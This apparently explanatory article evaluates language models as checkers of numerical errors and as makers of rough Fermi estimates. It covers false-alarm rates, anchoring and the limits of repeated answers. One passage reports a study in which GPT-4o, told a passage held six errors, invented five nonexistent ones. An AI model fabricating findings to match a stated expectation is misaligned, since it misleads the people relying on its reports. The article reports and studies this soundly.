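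Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, got everything right, but partly because of a flaw in the test. Changing $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, and those decimals stand out in accounts that otherwise use whole millions. Some of the model's explanations mentioned them. When Panda rounded the altered figures to match the rest of the accounts, Claude's detection rate fell from 100% to 79%, a fairer estimate of its ability, and it still raised no false alarms. Qwen 3 fell from 94% to 84%, and Llama 4 Maverick stayed at 66%. Panda didn't repeat the test with all the models.

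To find out why the models flagged so many clean accounts, Panda reviewed GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms. In 39 of them, the model's arithmetic was correct, but the accounts left out some items. For Cisco, it added cash, money owed by customers and inventory, and got $18.2 billion. The accounts gave total current assets of $35.0 billion, so the model reported an inconsistency. The other $16.8 billion was in items such as prepaid expenses, which the test's simplified accounts didn't list. GPT-4.1 passed only two clean sets of accounts, those of UPS and Berkshire Hathaway, whose listed items happened to add up to roughly the right totals.

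The checklist in the prompt probably explains some of the false alarms. One item was to check whether cash, money owed by customers and inventory add up to total current assets, but for most companies they don't. Another was to check whether current assets plus property and equipment equal total assets, which leaves out goodwill and long-term investments. A model that followed the checklist literally would find errors everywhere, even though the prompt also included an instruction to flag only genuine ones. Panda acknowledges this and has published a revised prompt with the instruction "Do not assume visible component line items exhaust a subtotal", but hasn't yet used it to compare the models. The checklist may not explain all the false alarms, because MiniMax M2.5 also flagged every clean set without it.

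It isn't clear why Claude Sonnet 4 avoided the trap when two newer models from the same company, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged everything. Panda suggests that training, the prompt or the different ways of accessing the models may explain it. Users can't assume that a new version of a model will raise as few false alarms as the old one.

Panda doubts that running code would help, because a calculator would only confirm that Cisco's three items don't add up to the total. Panda's test of an ordinary program supports this. When the program checked 15 relations that hold exactly, it found 53% of the 1,942 errors in the full collection and flagged none of the clean sets of accounts. When Panda extended it to 30 relations, including sums over incomplete lists, it found every error but also flagged every clean set. The program's arithmetic was correct both times, so the difference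 came from the relations it checked.

The program with 15 relations would be more useful than most of the models in the table, although its clean record is less impressive than it looks, because Panda built the clean accounts to satisfy those relations and real accounts are messier. Still, anyone setting up such a check could first use a program to test the relations that must hold exactly, and use a language model only for the rest.

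### Two ways of counting false alarms

Both studies tested GPT-5.5. Zubeldia and colleagues report that, with the full instructions, its false-positive rate was 3.4% in astrophysics and 13% in machine learning, while Panda reports a rate of 100%. The two studies' rates are not comparable because they are percentages of different things.

Panda counts false alarms per document, so a clean set of accounts is one false alarm if a model flags it at all. Zubeldia and colleagues report the share of all flags on the unaltered papers that were clearly false. SKEPTHICAL, for example, raised 106 flags on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, and three of them (2.8%) were clearly false. If those three were in different papers, 20% of the papers had a false alarm, so a rate of 2.8% per flag can be the same result as a rate of 20% per document.

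"Clean" also has a different meaning in each study. Panda's clean accounts contain no errors by design, so every flag on them is wrong. The unaltered research papers contain real faults, and a system gets credit for reporting them. Because the false-positive rate there is the share of flags that are false, a system can lower it by adding many safe remarks about minor faults, without removing any false alarms. Conversely, with the full instructions, GPT-5.5 raised 9 false flags on the machine-learning papers instead of 12, but its false-positive rate rose from 9% to 13% because it raised far fewer flags overall.

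The share of flags that were false also varied widely by type. For the stronger systems combined, 30% of flags about mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. Verdicts on false alarms are less certain than verdicts on detection, because the AI judges often disagreed about whether a general criticism was fair and no person checked their decisions.

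A reader deciding whether to open a flagged document needs the rate per document, while a reader working through the flags in a document that is already open needs the rate per flag.

### Spreadsheets, long documents and older models

A single wrong entry can be harder for models to find than a wrong formula. *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (Thorne, 2025) tested whether 20 models, all from mid-2025 or earlier, could find 12 errors planted in a simple profit-and-loss spreadsheet for a computer chip factory. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12, the median model found 9, and GPT-4o mini found 2. The more advanced models were good at spotting formulas that referred to the wrong cells, but many models missed a unit price entered as 50 instead of 500.

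Comparing the price with its value in other months would have caught the error. Recomputing the spreadsheet wouldn't have, because the formulas would have multiplied the wrong price correctly. Checks on values that should stay the same or change slowly are easy to forget because no formula connects the cells.

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, August 2026) tested models on 973 financial documents, most of them Chinese, with 4,123 planted errors. The study ran the GPT models in May 2025, so the results describe an earlier generation. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 48% on a measure that combines error detection with the share of flags that are right, and human readers scored 64%.

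The combined score doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms. GPT-4o found 57% of the errors that require reasoning, such as wrong calculations and contradictory figures, while the human readers found 44%. But only 28% of GPT-4o's flags were right, compared with 85% of the humans'. The scoring slightly overstates the model's false alarms, because it counted a flag as wrong if the model found the right sentence but named the wrong type of error. GPT-4o had also generated the planted errors, which may have made them easier for it to find.

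Long documents were much harder. The best score by any model was about 60% on short industry research reports and under 10% on bond prospectuses, which were among the longest documents. A checker that reads a long document in parts may avoid some of this drop, but it then needs another way to compare numbers that are far apart.

Another study from August 2026, Alharbi's *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, also tested older models. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and had two open models review them, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large (from November 2024). The models found 12% of the errors, and 22% when they were also told to check each paper's claims against its results, tables and figures. Some of the errors were numbers in the abstract or introduction that Alharbi had changed to contradict the results. Given only the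 text and no extra instruction, Qwen noticed about 1% of these and Pixtral 36%.

These figures are far below those of the 2026 models in the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, and they shouldn't be used to judge current systems. But the prompt has the same effect in both. A model asked for a general review may not check the numbers, and asking it to do so takes one sentence.

### What a flag is worth

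A flag is useful if it is likely to be right, which depends on both the checker's accuracy and how common errors are. Suppose 2% of documents contain an error. Then 20 out of 1,000 documents contain an error and 980 don't.

A checker with the 79% detection rate that Claude Sonnet 4 reached on the rounded accounts would flag about 16 of the 20 faulty documents in a set of 1,000. The model raised no false alarms on the 43 clean sets Panda tested, but so small a sample is compatible with a true false-positive rate as high as 8.2%. At that rate, the checker would also flag about 80 of the 980 correct documents, and only 16 of its 96 flags, or one in six, would be right.

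If 20 of 1,000 documents contain an error, a checker with 100% detection and a 95% false-positive rate, like most of the models that Panda tested, flags all 20 along with 931 correct documents. About one flag in fifty is right, so a flagged document is barely more likely to contain an error than one picked at random.

The general formula is

share of flags that are right = *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

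where *p* is the share of documents with an error, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-positive rate per document. When errors are rare, *f* matters most, because it applies to nearly all the documents. Raising detection from 79% to 100% in the first example would only improve the share of correct flags from 16% to 20%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 8.2% to 1.6% would raise it to half.

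By the same statistical method that gives 8.2% for 43 clean documents, a user would have to test a checker on about 235 clean documents, with no false alarms, to be confident that its false-alarm rate is below 1.6%. Few of the tests described here use nearly that many clean documents.

Flags may still be useful when only one in six is correct. If each flag takes five minutes to look into, a person could check all 96 in eight hours and find 16 errors, while reading all 1,000 documents with the same care would take 83 hours. About one in 200 of the unflagged documents would contain an error, compared with one in 50 of all the documents. Whether the check is worth eight hours depends on how much harm the errors would do.

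The same checker's flags would be right more often if errors were more common. If 20% of documents contained an error, 71% of its flags would be correct. A team that tests its checker on documents full of planted errors will therefore see a much higher share of correct flags than its users will see on ordinary documents.

### How common errors are in published papers

Most research papers seem to contain small mistakes. The Black Spatula Project seeks volunteer specialists to verify the errors that models flag, but its home page gives no detection or false-positive rates.

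In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5, a model from August 2025, to check 2,500 papers from leading AI conferences and a journal. It looked for objective mistakes such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions between text and tables, and a second pass by the same model removed flags that looked false. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99% of the papers.

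People then examined 316 of these flags and confirmed 263, or 83%. That is much better than one in six, which the formula may explain, since a flag is more likely to be correct when nearly every paper contains several mistakes. The 83% may be too high for papers in general, though, because the researchers chose the 60 papers from those in which the checker had already flagged a potentially serious mistake. They were also checking the output of their own system.

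To measure detection, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If it also finds 60% of real mistakes, and 83% of its 4.7 flags per paper are right, the average paper contains about 6.5 mistakes, more than the checker flags. This is a rough estimate, since planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor. Human reviewers judged 86 of the 263 to be potentially substantive, meaning that they could change a result or mislead a typical reader. The checker put 76 in that category, including 62 of the reviewers' 86. It was therefore a reasonable guide to which mistakes mattered, but it classed 24 of the potentially substantive ones as minor.

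Comparing numbers with each other would find only a fraction of the flagged mistakes, because only about 9% were in tables and figures and more than half were in mathematics. It would have missed one confirmed mistake, in a paper that said a dataset contained 30 million pairs of phrases and that the researchers had trained on the first 15 million. Those two numbers are consistent, but the dataset contains about 0.3 million pairs. GPT-5 had no search tool, so the correct figure could only have come from its training.

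## Making an independent rough estimate

A document's numbers can all be consistent with each other and still be wrong by a factor of a hundred, as in the paper that claimed 30 million pairs of phrases. To catch such an error, the checker needs a number from outside the document. A person who has no time to look one up can estimate it from things they already know. A language model can do the same in seconds, and it can draw on more populations, densities and prices than any one person. The estimate can be rough, but it has to be independent of the document's inputs and formula.

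### Three routes to an estimate

Most rough estimates come from multiplying component quantities, adjusting a known quantity of the same kind, or bracketing the answer between two safe bounds. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) wrote prompts for all three methods in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*.

One question can illustrate them. An entry in QURI's *$300 Fermi Model Competition*, a 2025 contest for estimates made with AI, needed to know how much labour it takes to build a city for a million people. (QURI is the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a non-profit that develops estimation software.)

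Multiplying parts means splitting the quantity into factors that are easier to guess. In the entry, drafted with the Chinese model DeepSeek, 10,000 workers spend 3 to 5 years on roads, water and power, and 20,000 workers spend 5 to 10 years on buildings. Planning and site preparation bring the total to between 150,000 and 300,000 person-years. This method suits quantities with a clear structure whose parts are better known than the whole. Fortuna and Bertalanič prompt the model for a short chain of factors, each with a round value and a unit, and warn that the most common failure is dropping or adding a factor of ten.

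Adjusting a known quantity needs only a reference and a ratio. The entry also mentioned that about 60,000 workers built Brasília in five years for 500,000 people. That is 300,000 person-years, so a city twice the size would need about 600,000. This method works well when a closely related quantity is well known, but its accuracy depends on how similar the two are. The entry presented Brasília as validating its first estimate, presumably because 300,000 was within the range. But Brasília housed half as many people as the city being estimated, so the two estimates differed by a factor of two to four.

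Bracketing, which means estimating from a lower and an upper bound, suits quantities that have no obvious parts to estimate separately and no similar quantity to compare them with. Building a city for a million people surely takes more than 50,000 person-years, which is under three weeks of work per resident, and less than 5 million, which is five years per resident. The estimate is the geometric mean of the bounds (the square root of their product), which is 500,000. That is ten times the lower bound and a tenth of the upper one, so if the true value lies between the bounds, the estimate is off by at most a factor of ten. The ordinary average, about 2.5 million, could be 50 times too high.

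A carelessly chosen bound pulls the geometric mean towards it, so Fortuna and Bertalanič prompt the model to tighten whichever bound has the weaker argument before taking the mean. Sometimes a checker needs only one bound. For example, the original exposure estimate for the black plastic spatula looked wrong because it exceeded the most a typical spatula could release in five years.

### Why errors partly cancel

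When you multiply several independent guesses, their errors usually offset each other to some extent, because the guesses are rarely all too high or all too low. The errors would multiply if the guesses were all wrong in the same direction.

Suppose an estimate has four factors, and each is as likely to be twice its true value as half of it. There are 16 equally likely combinations.

| Factors that are too high | Combinations | Result |
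|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 16 times too high |
| 3 | 4 | 4 times too high |
| 2 | 6 | Exactly right |
| 1 | 4 | 4 times too low |
| 0 | 1 | 16 times too low |

The result is within a factor of 4 in 14 of the 16 cases.

The general rule comes from the log error. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the log errors of the factors add up. When independent errors add, their variances (the squares of their spreads) add too. If each of *n* factors has a spread of *s* in log units, the product has a variance of *ns*² and a spread of

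*s* × √*n*.

An error of a factor of 2 is 0.30 in base-10 log units. If four factors each have an independent error of that size, the combined error is 0.30 × √4 = 0.60, which is a factor of 4. The spread is the same if the estimate divides by a factor instead of multiplying by it, because only the sign of that factor's log error changes.

If the spreads differ, the largest one contributes most to the uncertainty in the result. If three factors are accurate to within 1.5 times and a fourth only to within 10 times, the result is accurate to within about 11 times, so improving the first three would be a waste of effort.

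Splitting a quantity into more parts doesn't always improve the estimate. Multiplying five parts that are each good to a factor of 3 gives a result good to a factor of 12, which is worse than a direct guess good to a factor of 10.

Raising a quantity to a power also multiplies its log error by that power. Another contest entry calculated how high a mountain somebody could ship across the Atlantic for $500 billion. At $10 a ton, the budget is enough to ship 50 billion tons of rock, which would make a cone about 2,500 metres high. The height depends on the cube root of the volume, so if shipping cost twice as much, the mountain would be only a fifth lower. Squaring increases the error instead. Stopping distance depends on the square of speed, so doubling the speed by mistake makes the estimated distance four times too long.

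All this assumes that the errors are independent. If each pair of factors has correlated errors, with correlation *r*, the spread of the product becomes

*s* × √(*n*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)).

When four factors, each accurate to within a factor of 2, are multiplied together, the result is accurate to within about a factor of 9 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. If the correlation is 1, none of the errors cancel, and the result is accurate only to within a factor of 16.

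Errors are correlated when several inputs come from the same faulty source or the estimator tends to guess in one direction. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that all 15 of the open models they tested overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. They measured this on final answers, but if it also holds for factors, a product of several small factors will usually be too high. A shared error can also help, since a wrong population figure cancels if it appears in both halves of a ratio.

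### A year's concrete in the Grand Canyon

Sentinel (2026) publishes a set of Fermi questions with reference answers and the full reasoning of the models that attempted them. One question is what fraction of the Grand Canyon a year's worth of the world's concrete would fill.

The reference answer starts with cement, the powder that binds sand and gravel into concrete. The world produces 4.0 to 4.2 billion tonnes of it a year, and a cubic metre of concrete contains 300 to 400 kilograms. That makes about 11.8 billion cubic metres of concrete a year. The canyon's volume is 4.17 trillion cubic metres, so one year's concrete would fill about 0.28% of it.

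The model estimated that the world produces 2.5 to 7 billion tonnes of concrete a year and divided by concrete's density, 2.4 tonnes per cubic metre. For the canyon, it multiplied length, width and depth, then reduced the result by 50% to 70% because the sides slope. This gave about 3.76 trillion cubic metres, within 10% of the official figure. Its final answer was about 0.00046, about a sixth of the correct value.

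The reasoning is orderly and nearly all the arithmetic is correct, but the tonnage is wrong. The model recalled seeing estimates of 4 to 5 billion tonnes for concrete, which is roughly the figure for cement. Cement makes up only about a seventh of concrete's weight, so the true figure for concrete is about 28 billion tonnes.

The model then tried to confirm the total "from first principles". It guessed 2 to 3 billion tonnes for China and the same for the rest of the world, which gave about the total it had started with. This was not an independent estimate, because the model had no separate basis for either guess and probably chose them to fit the total. A better test would have been to calculate how much cement 4.2 billion tonnes of concrete contains, which is about 0.6 billion tonnes. The world makes about 4 billion tonnes of cement a year, so the concrete total was far too low.

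The model's 90% interval also missed the reference answer. Combining its five input ranges with the square-root rule gives roughly 0.00024 to 0.00088, and the reference answer is three times the upper end. Even setting every input to whichever end of its range raises the answer would give only 0.0015. An input's range covers uncertainty about its value, but not the possibility that it is the wrong quantity to use.

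Sentinel gives the model's log bias as -1.78 without stating the base of the logarithm. It must be a natural logarithm, because dividing the two fractions gives about 6, and the natural logarithm of 6 is 1.79. In base 10, which Sentinel's *REALFP* (2026) uses for a related set of questions, a score of -1.78 would mean the answer was 60 times too low. The actual log error in base 10 is -0.79.

### Finding the input behind a gap

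When an estimate and a claim disagree, the next step is to find where they diverge. The two often use different inputs, as they do here, so the checker first looks for intermediate quantities that appear in both calculations. For the canyon, these are its volume and the volume of concrete.

| Quantity | Model | Reference | Effect on the model's answer | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete (billion cubic metres) | 1.74 | 11.8 | 6.8 times too low | -0.83 |
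| Canyon (trillion cubic metres) | 3.76 | 4.17 | 1.1 times too high | +0.04 |
| Fraction filled | 0.00046 | 0.0028 | 6.1 times too low | -0.79 |

The log errors add up to the total, so the concrete estimate accounts for the whole gap and the canyon estimate slightly reduces it. The volume of concrete depends only on tonnage and density, and the density is right, so the error must be in the tonnage.

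Often a document gives only its final number, with no intermediate figures to compare. The checker can then work out how much each input alone would have to change to close the gap. Reaching 0.0028 by changing only the canyon's volume would mean reducing it to about 0.6 trillion cubic metres. With the model's length and width, that gives an average depth of about 93 metres, which anyone who has seen a photograph of the Grand Canyon would recognise as too shallow. Changing only the concrete would mean raising it to just over 25 billion tonnes. Few people can tell whether that is absurd, so the checker should look up the concrete figure.

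The input with the widest range is another good place to start. The model's range for concrete production contributed about 64% of the variance in its answer, so looking up that one input would have reduced the uncertainty more than refining all the others. But this doesn't work when the model is confident in a wrong input, because that input's range can be very narrow.

### Writing the estimate as code

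The model wrote its canyon estimate in Squiggle, QURI's programming language for estimates with uncertain inputs. The expression `to(12, 18)` stands for a quantity with a 90% chance of being between 12 and 18, and Squiggle combines such ranges automatically. Each input has its own line and name, so a reader can find the faulty tonnage, replace it and rerun the calculation.

Code also records exactly which numbers an estimate used. The model's prose gave 2 to 8 billion tonnes of concrete as a reasonable 90% interval, but its code used 2.5 to 7 billion. The published result came from the code, so the code's interval is the one to check.

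QURI's *Introducing Squiggle AI*, which announced a tool that writes Squiggle programs on request, reports that even skilled human experts often make errors in their own models. The tool's primary user, Ozzie of QURI, says that it cut the time to build a model from 2 or 3 hours to between 10 and 30 minutes, and that the unedited output is often good enough for a quick gut check. At that point, QURI had no quantitative measure of the output's quality, partly because the true answers to cost-effectiveness questions are hard to establish.

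Running code ensures that the arithmetic is right, but the inputs may still be wrong. When Fortuna and Bertalanič had small models list factors for a calculator to multiply, the share of answers wrong by more than a factor of 100 rose from 52% to 67%. They suggest that multiplying several bad factors can produce a larger error than a single bad guess. This may not apply to stronger models, since the models they tested had thinking modes switched off. But it is a reason to compare the program's output with a direct guess before trusting it.

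The entries in QURI's contest show why it helps to vary the inputs. One asked how many lives a year people in the West could save by giving 10% of their income to highly effective charities. It used the formula

lives saved = 12 million × (1 − e^(−donations ÷ $100 billion)).

With donations of $4 trillion, the exponent is −40 and the expression in brackets is practically 1, so the answer of 12 million is just the assumed maximum. Cutting donations by 90% would only lower it to 11.8 million. Anyone who reran the formula with different donations would see that they hardly affect the answer, even though the formula appears to calculate what the money would achieve.

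Contestants also had to correct the models. DeepSeek assumed an arbitrary base area for the mountain until its user told it to use the angle at which loose rock settles, and the contestant who made the charity estimate had to fix some of the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini. These models were from early 2025, and current ones probably need less help.

The contest's judging shows a risk of asking a model whether an estimate is good. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each entry three times, with 40% of the marks for surprise and 20% each for relevance, robustness and the quality of the entry's model. None of the marks were for accuracy, which would have been hard to assess for most of the questions. The winning entry estimated that climate migration could produce nearly 300,000 extra patents over 30 years. A wrong input is one of the easiest ways to get a surprising result, though surprise may be a fair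 aim for a contest. The scores also contained an error, which a participant found after QURI had announced the results, and correcting it changed the winner.

### Hiding the claimed number

A checker can show the model the claimed number before or after asking for an estimate. People who see a number first tend to give estimates close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Language models often do the same.

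Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models on 60 questions. They asked, for example, whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then how many it has. They repeated each question many times with a high suggestion and a low one, and divided the difference between the median answers by the difference between the suggestions. A score of 0 means the suggestion made no difference, and 1 means the answers moved as far as the suggestions did. People usually score 0.4 to 0.6. GPT-4o averaged 0.34 and DeepSeek-R1 0.28.

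These averages may be somewhat high, because Huang and colleagues chose questions that bring out anchoring and counted movements away from the suggestion as positive. Still, an effect this large would greatly weaken a sanity check. Suppose a model would estimate 100 on its own, and the document claims 1,000. If the estimate moves 34% of the way to the claim, it becomes about 400, and the gap between estimate and claim shrinks from a factor of 10 to a factor of 2.5.

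The size of the anchoring effect depends heavily on how researchers test for it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes 2,430 versions of an anchoring test, varying the model, question, prompt and presentation of the number. The results ranged from estimates that moved away from the suggested number to an anchoring index above 1, so no single figure predicts how far a given model's estimate will move in a given check.

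More thinking may not solve the problem. The two reasoning models that Huang and colleagues tested anchored least often overall, but they were also among the most capable models, which may explain the result. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) varied the thinking allowance within the same models and found no reliable reduction in bias. That test was limited because some models hardly used the extra allowance. GPT-5.1 averaged 116 to 118 tokens (word fragments) of thinking whether its limit was 1,024 or 8,192. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring on all five of Kraishan's anchoring questions, but with so few questions the result could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

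A number can have even more influence if the prompt presents it as a fact. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) asked six models to find the language errors in short passages and told them how many there were, sometimes giving a number two too high and sometimes two too low. The high and low numbers differed by four, and the GPT and Claude models' counts shifted by 3.3 to 3.7 between them. The two Gemini models' counts shifted by about 0.2 or less. In one passage, GPT-4o found one real error when it was given no number. When told there were six, it repeated that one and invented five more. The models may simply have been following instructions, but it is still better to leave the expected number out of the prompt, as Yang recommends.

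Some evidence favours showing the model a number. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) reports that models solve exact mathematics problems better when the prompt includes a candidate answer to verify first, especially if that answer is correct. But a model can test a candidate answer to an equation by substituting it, and there is no such test for the amount of concrete in the world. It therefore makes sense to show the claimed number when the model is recomputing it from stated inputs, and to hide it when the model is making an independent estimate.

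The estimate should come from a new conversation, because a model that has read the document has seen the claimed number. The prompt should define the quantity precisely, with its unit, place and year. A model asked vaguely about a data centre's "water use" might estimate water withdrawn when the document means water evaporated. The prompt should also leave out the claim and any figures that would reveal it, such as a total and a percentage that give the claim when multiplied. The checker saves the estimate before comparing it with the claim.

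Even if the estimate matches the document's claim, the document's inputs may still be wrong. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) found that reasoning models checking a solution often work out the answer themselves, then overlook or excuse faulty steps if the final answer is right. A checker who needs to rely on the inputs as well as the result should therefore test the inputs separately.

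## How accurate model estimates are, and what repetition adds

A rough estimate is useful as a check only if it is usually closer to the truth than the mistakes it should catch. Researchers mostly measure the accuracy of model estimates with realFP, a set of 928 Fermi questions with reference answers. Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021) gathered the questions from quizzes, science olympiads and web pages for *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* and set aside 558 for testing.

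They adapted the scoring from the olympiads. An exact answer scores 1, and each factor of ten in either direction costs a third of a point:

score = 1 − |log error| ÷ 3, with a minimum of 0.

The Grand Canyon estimate had a log error of −0.79, so it would score 1 − 0.79 ÷ 3, or 0.74. An answer ten times too high scores 0.67, and one off by a factor of 1,000 or more scores 0. The olympiads give full marks for any answer in the right order of magnitude, but under this formula the score falls continuously as the error grows, so an answer three times too high scores 0.84.

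Subtracting an average score from 1 and multiplying by 3 gives the average error in orders of magnitude. An average score of 0.5 means an average error of 1.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 32. This understates the worst misses, because the score caps errors at a thousandfold.

### Scores from 2021 to 2026

In 2021, Kalyan and colleagues trained Google's language model T5 on some of the questions, and it scored 0.21 on the rest. Answering "1,000" to every question scored 0.22. A much simpler program that predicted a number from the wording of the question scored 0.32.

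Even good scores could be accidental. When asked how many people are airborne over Europe at any moment, a version of T5 that wrote out its calculation multiplied 10,000 airborne people by "10 stations in Europe" and got 100,000. The calculation made no sense, but the answer scored 0.98 because it was close to the reference answer of 85,090.

*Navigating the Fermi Multiverse* (Rahgouy, Babaei Giglou and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-3.5 write each estimate as a short program. The model scored 0.23 from the question alone and 0.52 when the prompt supplied the necessary facts, so a large part of the difficulty was knowing those facts. But 42% of the programs it wrote from the question alone failed to run. If those scored 0, as under Kalyan and colleagues' rules, the rest averaged about 0.40.

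That agrees with a later test in which GPT-3.5 answered directly. Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 with prompts of increasing detail in *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task*. Averages ranged from 0.398 for GPT-3.5 with the plainest prompt to 0.500 for GPT-4 with the most detailed. All three models did better on clearly worded questions.

The paper's figures are slightly inconsistent, though. With the most detailed prompt, GPT-4 scored 0.568 on 252 clear questions and 0.499 on the other 304, which gives a weighted average of 0.53, but the paper reports GPT-4's overall score as 0.500. Separate runs may account for the difference.

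In May 2026, Sentinel gave 557 of the test questions to an unnamed frontier model, without examples or supplied facts. The median score was 0.737, which corresponds to being off by a factor of about six. The average was lower, at 0.606, because some answers were far off and any answer the scoring program couldn't use counted as 0.

| Correct answer | Questions | Average score | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
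| Below 1 | 53 | 0.391 | 67 times |
| 1 to 1,000 | 156 | 0.671 | 10 times |
| 1,000 to 1 million | 146 | 0.659 | 11 times |
| 1 million to 1 billion | 97 | 0.618 | 14 times |
| Above 1 billion | 105 | 0.530 | 26 times |

The model did worst on fractions and on very large numbers. Formatting may explain some of the trouble with fractions, since a model that answers "5" for 5% loses two thirds of a point when the reference is 0.05.

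The number of steps in the reference solution hardly mattered. Questions with one or two steps averaged 0.608 and those with five or more averaged 0.602, although errors should grow as an estimate multiplies more factors. Perhaps most of the error usually comes from a single bad input, however many factors there are. The model was also free to use fewer steps than the reference solution.

### When the reference answer is wrong

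Kalyan and colleagues warned that the facts behind their reference answers aren't always accurate, and some examples in their paper show this. One solution estimates a school's weekly water use by multiplying the daily figure by seven, although pupils don't usually attend at weekends. A model that used five days would lose 0.05 points, even though its assumption is more realistic. Another solution estimates how many cigarettes people have ever smoked by multiplying 6.9 trillion a year by 157 years, although people smoked fewer cigarettes a year in the 1860s than they do now.

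Sentinel found worse cases, including a physics question whose reference solution used the wrong formula. It tells reviewers not to assume that a low score means the model failed, and it has since started a new set of 29 questions with sourced and verified answers.

Fortuna and Bertalanič searched 529 realFP questions for errors of this kind. They flagged 29 questions (5.5%) on which their 15 models roughly agreed with one another but differed from the reference answer by a factor of at least 32. They could check the answers to four of these independently, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed.

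If all 29 references were wrong, a perfect model would lose 0.5 to 1 point on each, lowering its average by 0.03 to 0.055. That is a small part of the gap between 0.606 and 1. But the search could find only large errors, and it would miss any question where the models share the reference's mistake. It could also flag a correct reference if the models were all wrong together. As models improve, wrong references will make up a growing share of their apparent errors, and realFP will become less useful for comparing the best ones.

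### What 2.5 million answers show

An obvious way to get better estimates from an unreliable model is to ask it many times and average the answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this with 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models, ranging from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Most of the models answered each realFP question about 350 times.

Depending on the model, 12% to 34% of single answers were right to an order of magnitude (within a factor of about 3), and 30% to 63% were off by more than a factor of 100. The most accurate model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, had a median error of a factor of 9. Two of the less accurate models had more than three times as many parameters.

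The models typically overestimated quantities below about 2 million and underestimated larger ones. For a model with a typical degree of this bias, the trend line puts the estimate about 13 times too high when the true answer is 2,000 and about 13 times too low when it is 2 billion. People make a similar error when they judge sizes, and it is a reasonable way to guess when you know very little. In a sanity check, a small model's estimate is therefore weak evidence against an enormous claim if it is only somewhat lower than the claimed figure.

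Fortuna and Bertalanič split each log error into a part shared by all of a model's answers to the same question and a part that varies from one answer to the next. The pull explains only about 17% of the shared part.

If the true answer is 1,000 and a model answers 20,000, 30,000 and 45,000, the geometric mean of its answers is 30,000. The shared error is therefore a factor of 30, while the individual answers are within a factor of 1.5 of the mean. More answers would make the estimate of that mean more precise, but wouldn't bring it closer to 1,000.

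For the median model, the shared part made up 90.6% of the variance in the errors.

### Why thirty answers are worth about one

The value of repetition follows from that percentage. Averaging estimates on a log scale means adding their log errors and dividing by the number of answers, *N*. For errors with a spread of *s* and a correlation of *r*, the formula for a product of correlated factors gives the spread of the sum, and dividing it by *N* gives the spread of the average:

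*s* × √((1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) ÷ *N*).

If the errors were independent, *r* would be 0 and the spread would shrink to *s* ÷ √*N*. The effective number of answers is the number of independent answers that would give the same spread as the correlated ones:

effective number = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*).

The correlation between two answers from one model is the shared part of the variance, 0.906. Thirty answers from one model are therefore worth 30 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.906), or 1.10 independent answers. With more answers, the effective number approaches 1 ÷ 0.906, so even a million would be worth only 1.10. Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so thirty of them are worth about 1.65.

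The measured gains were as small as the formula implies. Averaging thirty answers cut the typical model's error by 1.7%, and the largest cut for any model was 5.4%. If the answers had varied just as much but had no shared error, the cut would have been 74% to 79%.

The models weren't copying from each other, since every answer came before any contact between them. Once Fortuna and Bertalanič allowed for the shared error on each question, the remaining errors were practically uncorrelated. Repeated answers look far more reliable than they are, so their spread is a badly misleading margin of error. In a group of five answers from one model, the middle half typically spanned a factor of only 1.6, while the median error across all the models was a factor of 72.

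Averaging repeated answers helps when much of the error varies from one answer to the next. On 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, gpt-oss-20b's repeated answers had a correlation of only 0.194, so thirty of them carried about as much information as 4.5 independent answers. Averaging cut the model's error by 22%, but the median model's error fell by only 2% on the same questions. Fifteen questions are too few to show when averaging produces the larger gain.

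### Debate, mixtures and other remedies

In two further rounds, Fortuna and Bertalanič also showed the models each other's answers and let them revise their own. In teams of five copies of one model, this removed 93% of the disagreement. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies gave exactly the same final number on at least half of the questions.

Debate changed the models' shared error by less than 1%. The team's final error was 2.1% lower than that of a single answer, but reaching it took fifteen times as much computation. Models that revised their answers without seeing any others improved at least as much, so the small benefit of debate probably came from revising. A software fault showed some teams a garbled version of another member's number, but excluding those teams made no real difference to the results for teams built from one model.

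So if several copies of a model discuss a figure and agree on it, their agreement is worth very little as evidence.

A team of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams made up of copies of each one did on average, but it did not clearly beat the best of those single-model teams. Fortuna and Bertalanič calculated the results for all 4,928 possible mixtures of two to five models, and none was significantly better than a team of gpt-oss-20b copies. A mixture's accuracy depended almost entirely on how accurate its members were, and hardly at all on how different their errors were. At least among these models, one strong model is a better choice than a varied committee.

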